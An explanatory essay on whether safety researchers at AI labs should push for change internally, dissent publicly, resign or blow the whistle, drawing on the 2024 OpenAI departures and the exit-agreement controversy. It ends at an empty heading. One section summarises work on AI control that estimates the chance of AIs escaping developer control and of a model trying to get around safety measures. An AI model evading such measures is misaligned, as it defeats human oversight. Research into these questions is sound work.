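# Quiet influence or public dissent: the choice facing safety staff at AI labs

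## The choice facing safety staff at AI labs

Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable AI models, and their safety staff work to find, measure or reduce serious risks from those models. Some of these employees have come to believe that their own lab is acting dangerously, and they disagree about what someone in that position should do. They can stay and argue internally, stay and criticise the lab publicly, resign, or take what they know to the authorities or the press. The disagreement is mostly between people who share the same worries, and a run of departures from OpenAI in 2024 gave them real cases to argue over.

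Suppose a researcher tests a new model shortly before its release and finds that it would help an attacker break into well-defended computer networks. The safeguards that should make it refuse fail after a few hours of trying. She recommends delaying the release by two months. The executives read her report, hear from colleagues who think the safeguards are good enough, and set the launch for the following week. She still thinks they are wrong, but as far as she can tell, they have broken no rule.

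### What safety staff do, and who can overrule them

In its first safety framework, of December 2023, OpenAI assigned a dedicated team to research, test, monitor and forecast risks and report regularly to an internal Safety Advisory Group. Under the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under the first version, the board could also veto the chief executive when it judged the risks too high, according to SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023). At Anthropic, under the policy in force until February 2026, the chief executive and a designated safety officer made the final decision on whether a model had come near a dangerous level of capability. In both companies, safety staff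 supply evidence and advice to the people who make the decisions.

Investors rarely decide on individual launches, but they do decide whether a lab can pay for its next model, which gives executives who need the money a reason to release products. A board's formal powers also have practical limits. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

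The rules leave a lot to judgement. If a model reaches what OpenAI calls High capability, the company promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The researcher in the example and her executives could both accept this rule and still disagree about whether the safeguards are sufficient. If the executives make a bad decision through the proper channels, it may not count as wrongdoing that she can report.

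Even without the final say, she has inside knowledge, since she ran the tests and knows which safeguards the engineers finished in a hurry. Her access lets her raise the matter again and test the next model. Her work on the model she is worried about gives her credibility and makes her hard to dismiss as uninformed. She may also have a skill that the lab would struggle to replace.

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a January 2025 essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, makes that last point its main argument. An accomplished technologist had once told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but standout researchers were still earning $5 million a year or more, and losing them could be fatal to a lab, unlike the loss of programmers at an ordinary technology company. The essay is an investor's impression,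 supported by private conversations, and it concerns people who can build frontier models. It is less clear whether the same scarcity protects people who test them, because a lab can launch a product without its best evaluator more easily than it can train a model without its best engineers.

Together these assets make up her leverage, her power to change what the lab does. If she resigns, she loses her access on her last day. Her inside knowledge becomes more outdated with each new model, and contracts restrict what she may do with it in the meantime. She keeps her skill and credibility, and her credibility with the public may even rise.

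### The courses open to her

| Course | What it involves | What it costs | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet influence | Persuasion, advice and technical work inside the lab, with no public criticism | Time, and a continuing part in work she may think dangerous | Yes, though the disputed launch may be over by then |
| Open dissent | Public criticism of the lab or the industry while still employed there | Managers' trust, and possibly access or the job | Only in part: she can fall silent, but the statement stands |
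| Quiet resignation | Leaving without stating the objection publicly | Salary, equity not yet earned, access | The job is hard to get back; the silence can end at any time |
| Public resignation | Leaving and stating the objection publicly | The same, plus goodwill inside the lab and perhaps with other employers | Hardly |
| Whistleblowing | Disclosing inside information about wrongdoing or danger to an authority, an oversight body or the press | Legal risk, and often the job if the lab identifies her | No |

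The distinctions between these options are less clear than a table suggests. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes two researchers who left in the same week of February 2026. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in a *New York Times* essay that objected to, among other things, the company's advertising strategy. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, published a letter warning that the world was in peril but did not specify why he was leaving. Both resigned publicly, but only Hitzig challenged a particular decision by her employer.

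Safety staff don't have to pick one course and keep to it. A researcher could argue inside the lab for months, sign an open letter, and resign if the next launch goes the same way. She could leave quietly, stay on good terms with former colleagues, and speak publicly a year later. She could also report to a regulator and keep working at the lab. But if she resigns in protest, she can't easily return to quiet influence there, which is a reason to try the reversible courses first. That reason applies equally every month, however, so she could go on keeping her options open until the decision she cared about is long past.

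### Exit, voice and loyalty

Much of the writing on this choice borrows its vocabulary from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman began with a firm whose product is getting worse. Some customers choose exit and buy from a competitor, while others choose voice and complain to the managers, to the managers' superiors, or to anyone who will listen. Members of a club, a party or a government department have the same two options. *Exit, Voice, and the State*, a later article by Hirschman, calls these the two main "activist reactions" to discontent and describes voice as complaining while remaining a member or customer, in the hope of improving matters.

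One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. He came to suspect that the lorries were part of the reason, because they drew away the customers who would have complained the loudest. A later section considers how far this holds for AI labs.

Loyalty, his third term, is an attachment to the organisation that makes a member slower to leave and more willing to speak up. It has little to do with obedience. A loyal member may be the organisation's most persistent critic, because she thinks it can be fixed and wants to be there when that happens. At an AI lab, staff may be attached to their colleagues or the company's stated mission more than to its management.

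In these terms, quiet influence and open dissent are both voice. Quiet resignation is exit alone, while someone who resigns publicly uses their exit as an occasion for voice. Whistleblowing is voice that bypasses managers, and a person can do it before or after leaving.

The customer model fits badly in one respect, which Hirschman himself pointed out. Someone who switches soap brands is no longer affected by the old one, but parents who move a child from a poor public school to a private one still live among the people the public school educates. The researcher is in the parents' position. If the AI model is as dangerous as she thinks, resigning protects neither her nor anyone else from it, and changes only what she can do about it.

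### How pay and contracts shape the choice

Labs pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to acquire shares. The equity vests, which means that employees earn it over time. Many technology companies spread vesting over four years, with nothing vesting before a first date called the cliff. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* gives the example of an award of 20,000 shares with a one-year cliff. An employee who leaves after 11 months gets nothing, one who leaves after 12 months keeps 5,000 shares, and one who leaves after 24 months keeps 10,000. Employees who leave generally keep what has vested and forfeit the rest, though terms differ between labs and contracts.

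Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had been there for four months and that employees had to stay for six before their stock vested, so he had nothing left to gain from talking up Anthropic's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares worth a total of $6.6 billion, an average of roughly $11 million each, according to Mint's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million that the company allowed. OpenAI had made employees wait two years before selling any shares, so this was the first chance for many who had joined after the launch of ChatGPT.

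Shares in a private company have no open market, so their owners can generally sell only when the company arranges or permits it. OpenAI opened its next big sale, of about $7 billion in August 2026, to former as well as current employees, according to 李's *IPO前再套现* ("Cashing out again before the IPO"). But a former employee who can't freely sell her shares still has some reason to stay on good terms with the company, whatever her contract says.

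Equity can discourage safety staff from speaking out, but it can also give them the means to do so. Staff who leave forfeit their unvested equity, which is worth more as the lab's valuation rises. Those who hold vested shares may lose money if their warnings slow the lab down. Yet someone who has already sold $30 million of shares has the money to resign, hire a lawyer and risk being unpopular, while a colleague in her first year with rent due in San Francisco may not. The financial pressure to stay quiet is probably greatest for people with a lot of unvested equity and little savings.

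A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to disclose unpublished information she learned on the job, such as test results, unreleased models or internal arguments. It normally still binds her after she leaves. Labs have good reasons for these agreements, some of them related to safety, since a detailed account of how a model's safeguards fail also shows people how to get past them. But the agreements mean that a researcher can say publicly that she thinks a model is unsafe, yet cannot show anyone the test that convinced her. Readers then have to decide how far to trust her without seeing the evidence, which is held by the company she is accusing. The law overrides such agreements for some reports to the authorities, so a whistleblower may be able to share evidence with them that she could not reveal in a public resignation.

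A non-disparagement agreement forbids a person to criticise the company. It covers opinions and can cover true statements based only on public facts. Companies tend to offer one when an employee leaves, in exchange for severance pay or another benefit, and sometimes forbid the signer to mention that it exists. Outsiders then can't tell whether a former employee is silent because she has no complaint or because she signed. The pressure to sign is greatest when refusing puts vested equity at risk, because the employee could lose pay she has already earned. OpenAI's exit papers included such a threat until 2024, although the company said it had never carried it out.

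Labs have also written rules that help employees with complaints. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, let staff report possible breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer. In March 2026 Anthropic posted an update to its policy on such reports and on retaliation against the people who make them. These channels are for noncompliance, however, and the researcher in the example has a disagreement rather than a breach to report. The rules can also change while she is relying on them. The version that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause in certain conditions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says this makes it more likely that the company will deploy models with unacceptable risks. The analysis nonetheless describes a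 shift to a more positive view of the new policy as a whole, largely because of the risk reports the policy requires. Anthropic has since made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, so an employee can still argue for a pause but can no longer cite a commitment to one.

### Where the positions part

People can agree on all of this and still give the researcher opposite advice. Much depends on how much influence she has inside the lab. She gives up a lot by resigning if safety staff regularly delay launches or change how models are built, but much less than she thinks if they win only when the lab has little at stake. A Brookings essay calls AI researchers perhaps the most powerful workforce in modern history, but it acknowledges that there may be no single employee who can stop a release.

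What she would gain by leaving is uncertain. A resignation might prompt legislators, journalists or her former colleagues to act, or it might hold people's attention for a week while the lab hires a successor. According to the same essay, others take the places of those who leave, "often with similar ideas". That makes leaving less damaging to safety work, but also less of a threat to the employer.

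Those who favour staying often rely on the idea of saved influence. An employee avoids using up her goodwill, trust and access today so that she can use them on a later decision. This assumes that a decision far more important than the ordinary ones will come, that she will recognise it, and that she will still have influence to use. Critics doubt each of these assumptions. They suspect that unused influence fades, or that years of holding back change the employee.

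Her decision also affects other people. If the most worried members of a safety team leave one after another, those who remain may lose their allies and their majority in meetings. Or executives may listen to them more closely, having seen that staff do resign.

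## What happened at OpenAI in 2024

Several of the people who left OpenAI over safety in 2024 had first tried to change the company from inside, some from senior positions. They could also point to a written commitment from the company. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend.

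### The promise of 20%

The announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years and committed 20% of the compute that OpenAI had "secured to date". Teams inside a lab compete for compute, which is the use of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The Superalignment team needed a lot of it because they planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and run it on a vast scale. Leike wrote at the time that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

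The promise was less strict than it sounded. It had no yearly schedule and covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the pledged amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. OpenAI also pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment, a problem it expected many teams to work on, so it could arguably count chips that the Superalignment team never used.

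In May 2024 six people who knew the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). They said the team got an ordinary allocation, which the company reviewed every quarter. The team could apply for more chips between reviews, but executives routinely said no. According to the six, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

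One of these sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. A *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026 put the team's actual share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary on a news site for programmers. That share could fit the last reading, since OpenAI could have said that most of the compute was still to come, but the company closed the team after ten months.

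Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever stopped working at the company after Altman returned. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The sources described Sutskever as the only team member with enough political capital to win arguments over chips. If they were right, the team's leverage depended heavily on his standing with the other executives, which he had lost six months before he formally left.

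### Two firings and a resignation

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, a reasoning researcher who had also spent time on safety. Citing one person with knowledge of the matter, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had accused both men of leaking information. The reporters could not establish what information was allegedly leaked. Izmailov does not appear to have given his account publicly, but Aschenbrenner gave his in a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

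By his account, the trouble began in 2023, when he wrote a memo saying that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or research secrets. He showed the memo to colleagues and a few executives, who mostly called it helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of board members, who apparently pressed the executives about it. Human resources then gave him a formal warning. He said an HR representative told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

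The alleged leak concerned a different document, a set of notes on the safety and security measures OpenAI would need. Aschenbrenner had sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed a sensitive reference first, and that colleagues shared safety ideas like this all the time. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. AGI means AI that matches or surpasses people across most kinds of work. He had written the notes a couple of months after the company published its four-year goal for Superalignment, and he didn't think the date was a secret.

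OpenAI also told Aschenbrenner that he had been unforthcoming during its investigation and had discussed policy with outsiders in a way it disliked. He replied that he had forgotten who had received a document more than six months old. He also said OpenAI had told him it was firing him rather than warning him because he had already received a warning for the security memo. OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked about his account for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. It later told *The New York Times* that the concerns he had raised had not led to his dismissal.

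Both versions may be partly true. OpenAI may have believed that Aschenbrenner had broken its rules on confidential documents, and it might have forgiven the same breach by someone without a warning on file. Outsiders can't check, because the company holds the records. Aschenbrenner conceded that he had not always been diplomatic and that OpenAI had no obligation to keep him. If his account is right, though, the company punished him for taking a concern to its own board, so even this quiet form of influence carried a risk usually associated with speaking publicly.

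Daniel Kokotajlo resigned the same month. He had joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022 to forecast AI progress, and had come to believe there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more of its effort guarding against risks. Altman said he agreed, but little changed, according to Kokotajlo's account in a *New York Times* article reprinted by the NZ Herald. After watching the joint OpenAI-Microsoft board that reviewed new models, Kokotajlo also concluded that it rarely slowed anything down.

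In his farewell email, Kokotajlo told his team, but not the public, that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

### Sutskever, Leike and the end of the team

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure on 14 May. His public farewell contained no complaint, and he said he was confident that the company would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike posted only the words "I resigned" on 15 May and gave his reasons two days later. In posts quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, he wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for his research. But he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, he wrote, and they had reached a "breaking point".

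He wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute for crucial research. He also said that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His was the year's most prominent protest resignation, but he didn't urge his colleagues to follow him. He ended by telling OpenAI's employees that they could bring about the cultural change the company needed and that he was counting on them (reproduced in Goldman, 2024). In effect, he was asking them to stay and use their influence.

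Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike publicly and agreed that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They described an approach that put more emphasis on testing the models under development and less on theoretical ways to make far more powerful ones safe. So the two sides disagreed about both the kind and the amount of safety research the company needed.

OpenAI told the remaining members of Superalignment, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. They could still do safety research in their new groups, but they no longer had their own team, which OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its compute.

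### The exit papers

On the day Leike explained his resignation, the news site Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), which revealed what OpenAI asked people to sign when they left and why other former employees had said so little. Five days later, Vox published some of the documents in a second report.

A departing employee received a letter about her vested units, OpenAI's version of shares. To keep them, she had to sign a release within 60 days giving up legal claims against the company. OpenAI also asked her to sign an agreement never to criticise it or acknowledge that the agreement existed, and offered her nothing in return beyond what she had already earned.

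A departing employee could have much less than 60 days to decide whether to sign. In two cases that Vox examined, the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within the seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative warned him that not signing could affect his equity. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", but most departing employees signed.

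When one man refused the first version and went to a lawyer, OpenAI changed the threat. He could keep his units, but unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the share sales arranged by the company. He might then own units worth a lot of money and never be able to sell them. OpenAI could carry out this threat and still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity.

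Both threats had their legal basis in the incorporation documents of the company that held OpenAI's staff equity. Former employees who didn't sign the release within 60 days would lose their units. OpenAI could also use its "sole and absolute discretion" to cut to zero the holding of anyone whose employment it terminated. It alone decided who could sell in a tender offer.

Kokotajlo refused to sign and was prepared to lose all his vested equity, which was worth roughly $1.7 million and made up most of what he owned. Aschenbrenner turned down close to $1 million on similar terms, though his case was weaker in principle because OpenAI had fired him just before his first vesting date and was offering him equity he had not yet earned. He acknowledged that conditions on a severance payment might be different from conditions on vested equity. Kokotajlo's refusal also left him free to speak, and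 he told Vox by name that he had quit because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders.

Altman apologised the day after the first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a termination letter that contained the threat, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents in April 2023. When Vox asked how the clauses had got into those documents without Altman's knowledge, the company did not answer directly.

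Gizmodo took the signatures as evidence that Altman did know, but they don't prove it, since chief executives sign long legal documents that they haven't read closely. Some former staff did not believe Altman. Todor Markov, who had left OpenAI for its competitor Anthropic, said in a 2025 court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the practice (Fortune, 2025). Markov submitted the declaration in support of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

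By 22 May OpenAI had dropped most of the terms. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the ones they had signed, except where the promise was mutual. It also told former staff in writing that they would keep their vested units whether or not they had signed. At that point it had made no binding promise about tender offers. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else, and that the company did not expect this to change.

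### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them were current or former OpenAI employees. Five of the seven former employees gave their names, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously, because they feared retaliation, according to Kokotajlo. The other two signatories, one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind, both gave their names, so only one of the five people still at a lab signed openly.

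The letter asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other financial benefits.
2. They would give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns about risks to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which employees could also raise such concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.
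4. They would not retaliate against employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

OpenAI had already granted much of the first request when it changed its exit papers. The fourth asked for far more, because it would require a company to tolerate some leaks and let employees judge when the other channels had failed. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She pointed to existing channels for concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. Such a hotline partly meets the second request, but it doesn't give employees a route to regulators or an independent body.

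The signatories included people who had worked close to the technology, but they made few specific accusations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted this and considered whether the agreements they had signed might explain it. That is plausible, since OpenAI had released former staff from their promises not to criticise it but not from their duty of confidentiality.

Neither Sutskever nor Leike signed, although their departures had encouraged others to speak. Kokotajlo and his allies also called for government regulation because they doubted companies could police themselves.

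### The later departures

Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from roughly 30 to about 16 by August. His estimate doesn't cover everyone who worked on the safety of OpenAI's products. He described those who left as "individually giving up", which suggests they left because they were demoralised more than as part of a campaign.

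Some who left gave other reasons. John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over alignment research after Leike, left for Anthropic in August. He said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. Murati and McGrew, the executives whom Kahn's sources connected with the refusals of compute, resigned in September. Murati said she wanted time for her own exploration, and McGrew said he wanted a break.

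Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, left in October. His job had been to work out whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and neither was the world, but that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He left mainly because he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent, and because he thought he could do more for AI policy from outside. OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its members elsewhere.

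Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, left within weeks. She mentioned his departure and the end of the team, and said some of the changes at OpenAI over the previous year had unsettled her. She later testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

Not all of these exits were protests. But a gracious farewell is weak evidence that someone was content, because many of those who left still held OpenAI shares.

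### What the departures changed

The clearest result was the change to the exit agreements, and even that owed more to leaked documents than to anyone's resignation. Departing employees had accepted the terms for years, but OpenAI withdrew them within a week of the first Vox article. If Kwon's team really had spotted the problem a month earlier, the company might have fixed it eventually, but it announced the new terms only after the old ones were in the news.

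OpenAI made no comparable reversal on compute. It disbanded Superalignment after the team's two leaders left, and there is no public sign that it then gave the missing chips to other alignment researchers. It also kept releasing models. It had launched GPT-4o the day before it announced Sutskever's exit, and in September it released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. In a single announcement before the end of May, it said that it had begun training its next flagship model and was forming a new safety and security committee. The timing suggests that the criticism had some influence on the decision to form the committee, though OpenAI presented it as preparation for the new model.

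The contracts were also the easiest thing for OpenAI to give up. The company said it had never used the clause, and keeping it would have angered employees across the company, most of whom had no part in the dispute over safety. Delivering the compute would have taken chips away from products and new models, and delaying a release would have reduced revenue. This fits the view that public pressure wins concessions a lab can easily make. But it is only one company in one year, and the public record would not show a launch that executives quietly postponed because of the criticism.

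Whether Leike should have stayed is harder to say. The company disbanded his team within days of his resignation, which might have been harder with him still in charge. But he and Kahn's sources said the team had been losing the argument over compute for months while he was there.

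## The case for staying and saving influence

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, he told his remaining colleagues that he was counting on them to change the company. People who defend staying have several reasons to think such colleagues can achieve something, even at a lab that ignores most of their advice. They can see what the lab is building. They hold jobs that might otherwise go to people who worry less about safety. And if they pick few fights, their managers may listen when a bigger decision comes up. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

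### Ten people at a careless lab

Buck Shlegeris, in *Ten people on the inside* (2025), makes the case for staying at the kind of lab where it looks weakest. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on ways to use AI models safely even if the models turn out to be untrustworthy. He describes four situations that a developer might be in:

- **A full safety case.** The developer wants a structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough. Shlegeris takes this to mean a less than 1% chance that its AIs escape its control in their first year of deployment, and less than 5% if a model is trying hard to get around the safety measures. He doubts that companies under competitive pressure will hold themselves to this.
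- **Rushed but reasonable.** The developer takes the danger seriously but is in too much of a hurry to be careful.
- **Rushed and unreasonable.** The developer is bad at putting safety measures in place and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- **Existential war.** The developer is fighting for survival and doesn't mind whether it loses to the enemy or to an AI takeover.

Shlegeris then imagines ten employees of a rushed and unreasonable developer who are very worried about misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The company occasionally talks about AI risk but does not take misalignment seriously. The number is plausible, since Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had only a few more people than that working on AGI safety by August 2024. Shlegeris thinks some leading companies may be no more concerned than this if powerful AI arrives soon.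 He also thinks safety researchers spend too much time planning for a responsible developer with a comfortable lead.

The ten could attempt the same kinds of work as a responsible company. They could collect concrete evidence of danger to win over their colleagues, add safety measures that make a model less likely to escape, and try to build a model that people could more comfortably rely on. Shlegeris believes they could reduce the company's risk substantially if they were thoughtful.

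They would have to do this with very little political capital. They are free to act because, at many start-ups, people who are willing to do a job can often just do it. The company will put up with them as long as that is easier than firing them. So their measures have to use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's compute. The measures also have to be easy for everyone else to comply with, because the company will reverse anything that makes another team's work harder, though the ten can make their own part of the work as complicated as they like.

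The researcher's proposal to delay a launch by two months would fail both tests, because it would cost the company revenue and disrupt plans in every department. Shlegeris's ten would probably accept the launch and spend the two months on a safeguard they could run themselves. His case for staying therefore doesn't depend on persuading executives, and it would hold even if no decisive moment came.

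He also expects the ten to have help, because many more people who share their worries will work outside the company than inside it. If one careless company is far ahead, he suggests that more responsible competitors should perhaps focus on safety research that the leader could adopt. If several companies are level, the ten should focus on preventing a catastrophe at their own company and leave research for the public good to people elsewhere. On this view, a researcher who leaves for a nonprofit can still contribute to safety at her old lab, but only if someone there puts her work into practice.

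### How much ten people could get done

Several commenters thought the post overestimated what such a group could do. One of them, Rohin, said that in his experience at Google, almost nothing useful leaves everyone else's workflow untouched, since even asking another team for information takes up that team's time. One possible exception, he said, was checking the company's own use of its models after the fact, especially if the checks also produced analysis the company wanted. Another commenter replied that Google's systems are more complicated than most and that the ten would mostly deal with models used inside the company.

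They also disagreed about what share of compute the group would get. The commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to go as high as 3% started at 1%, because the group would be ten people out of about 1,000 researchers. He raised the figure because other teams could see the value of much of the group's planned work. Rohin lowered it from 1% to about 0.3%, because the company would value the group's work less than other research. A third reader pointed out that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team and then failed to deliver. But Rohin thought a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%, so the exact share may not matter much.

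Who the ten are matters more. Rohin said that ten AI safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't accomplish much, though a very well-chosen group might. The defender of the 3% figure agreed that some of the ten would need drive and political skill that are unusual in the field. This weakens the general advice to stay, because a good researcher with no talent for office politics may be better off elsewhere.

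Other commenters discussed how the company might respond. It could separate its teams so strictly that the ten never saw the riskiest work, or give its most advanced project to a small trusted group. It could also conclude that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. That last possibility gives the ten another reason to be cautious, since picking a fight could keep the next applicant from being hired.

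### Seeing the danger from inside

Kokotajlo could judge OpenAI's joint review board with Microsoft because he had seen it operate. As labs keep more of their research secret and use unreleased models more, outsiders will find it harder to tell when the danger has become acute. A worried employee might therefore stay to warn others when it does.

Joe Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, rejected this plan in 2025. He advises engineers not to join frontier labs and people already there to move elsewhere. He agrees that someone should be in a position to raise the alarm, but he gives three reasons to doubt that a new recruit will manage it.

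Rogero's first reason is that access depends on seniority. Labs know that employees might leak, so he expects them to reserve the most sensitive information for senior researchers and to tighten restrictions as the stakes rise. Some people already at the labs say privately that they would blow the whistle on an imminent danger, and a newcomer is unlikely to see more than they do. This is a good argument against joining a lab to watch it, but a weaker one against staying, because employees become senior by staying and someone who tests new models needs access to them. The lab could still exclude her from a separate, secret project, however long she had worked there.

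He also argues that an insider gets only one chance to blow the whistle. The law might stop a lab from firing a known whistleblower, but the lab can still move her away from sensitive work. Knowing this, she may wait until her warning no longer matters. Defenders of saving influence would agree that she has only one chance, and say she therefore shouldn't use it on an ordinary launch. They can add that several insiders have several chances, and that a group that speaks together is harder to sideline. But she may not get to choose which warning uses up her chance. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI held even an internal memo about security against him.

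His third point is that an alarm needs clear evidence. There will probably be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious, and a test result that terrifies an expert may mean little to a legislator. Rogero thinks the existing evidence is strong, so it is hard to say what would persuade people who remain unconvinced. The best answer is that staff can make the evidence clearer. Shlegeris puts concrete evidence of risk first on his list of things for the ten to work on, and an employee with access to the models can design a demonstration that a layperson would understand. She can also write down in advance which results would make her speak out, so that she doesn't keep changing her standard. But one commenter on Shlegeris's post noted that an irresponsible company might forbid her to publish such research or stop her from doing it.

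Even an employee who never sounds an alarm might keep allies outside the lab informed of important developments. Rogero doubts that this is worth much, because the employee's rank and contract still limit what she can know and pass on.

### Who would take her place

If a safety researcher resigns, the lab will probably hire someone else, so the effect of her leaving depends on her successor. A successor who cared less about the risks might accept weaker safeguards or write a less critical report. The lab would also lose one of the few people willing to object, and its work on more powerful models would continue much as before.

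The argument for staying holds only if a safety researcher's successor would be about as good as she is at making the lab's models more powerful, but worse at making them safe. If the lab couldn't replace her technical skill, her leaving might slow it down, which she may think is good. If her successor would be just as worried about safety, which the Brookings essay suggests is common, the argument is much weaker, at least at labs with plenty of suitable applicants.

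Shlegeris's argument for staying is strongest at labs with few concerned people, where the work is also likely to be most frustrating. He usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic because he thinks many others there would try to put reasonable safety measures in place, so one more person adds much less. That person might still have good reasons to work there, such as producing research that other companies can use.

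Rogero answers that the replacement argument ignores what else a researcher could do. He grants that an engineer who is no better than her likely replacement might not speed up AI progress by taking the job, although he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on an engineer not being too good at the work. But he thinks commercial pressure turns much of the safety research at labs into better products. His example is training models on people's ratings of their answers, which researchers developed to make AI do what people want and which helped make chatbots marketable. He also thinks governments could still act, and that people with technical skills should help them prepare. This argument should sway a researcher more if she would be good at policy work. She could also do technical safety research at a nonprofit, which Rogero suggests for people who want to keep using their machine-learning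 skills.

The first commenter on Shlegeris's post asked whether it implied that fewer people should quit labs in protest. Shlegeris replied that most of the leavers he had spoken to hadn't really left in protest, and most had not criticised their company directly afterwards. He said they had found the work very unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere. Another commenter, Zac, said that the few who did leave over safety policies had not seen staying as viable. Others disagreed with him and counted about six people who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left.

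If Zac is right, the advice to stay comes too late for many of the people it is meant for, because they have already tried to get something done and concluded that they can't. One commenter suggested that a person's decision to quit might show how little her safety work was achieving. Quitting is weak evidence of this, because an exhausted researcher may underestimate what she could still do, and because people also leave for better jobs. But those who left know things about their teams that an outside adviser does not.

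### Earning trust by picking few fights

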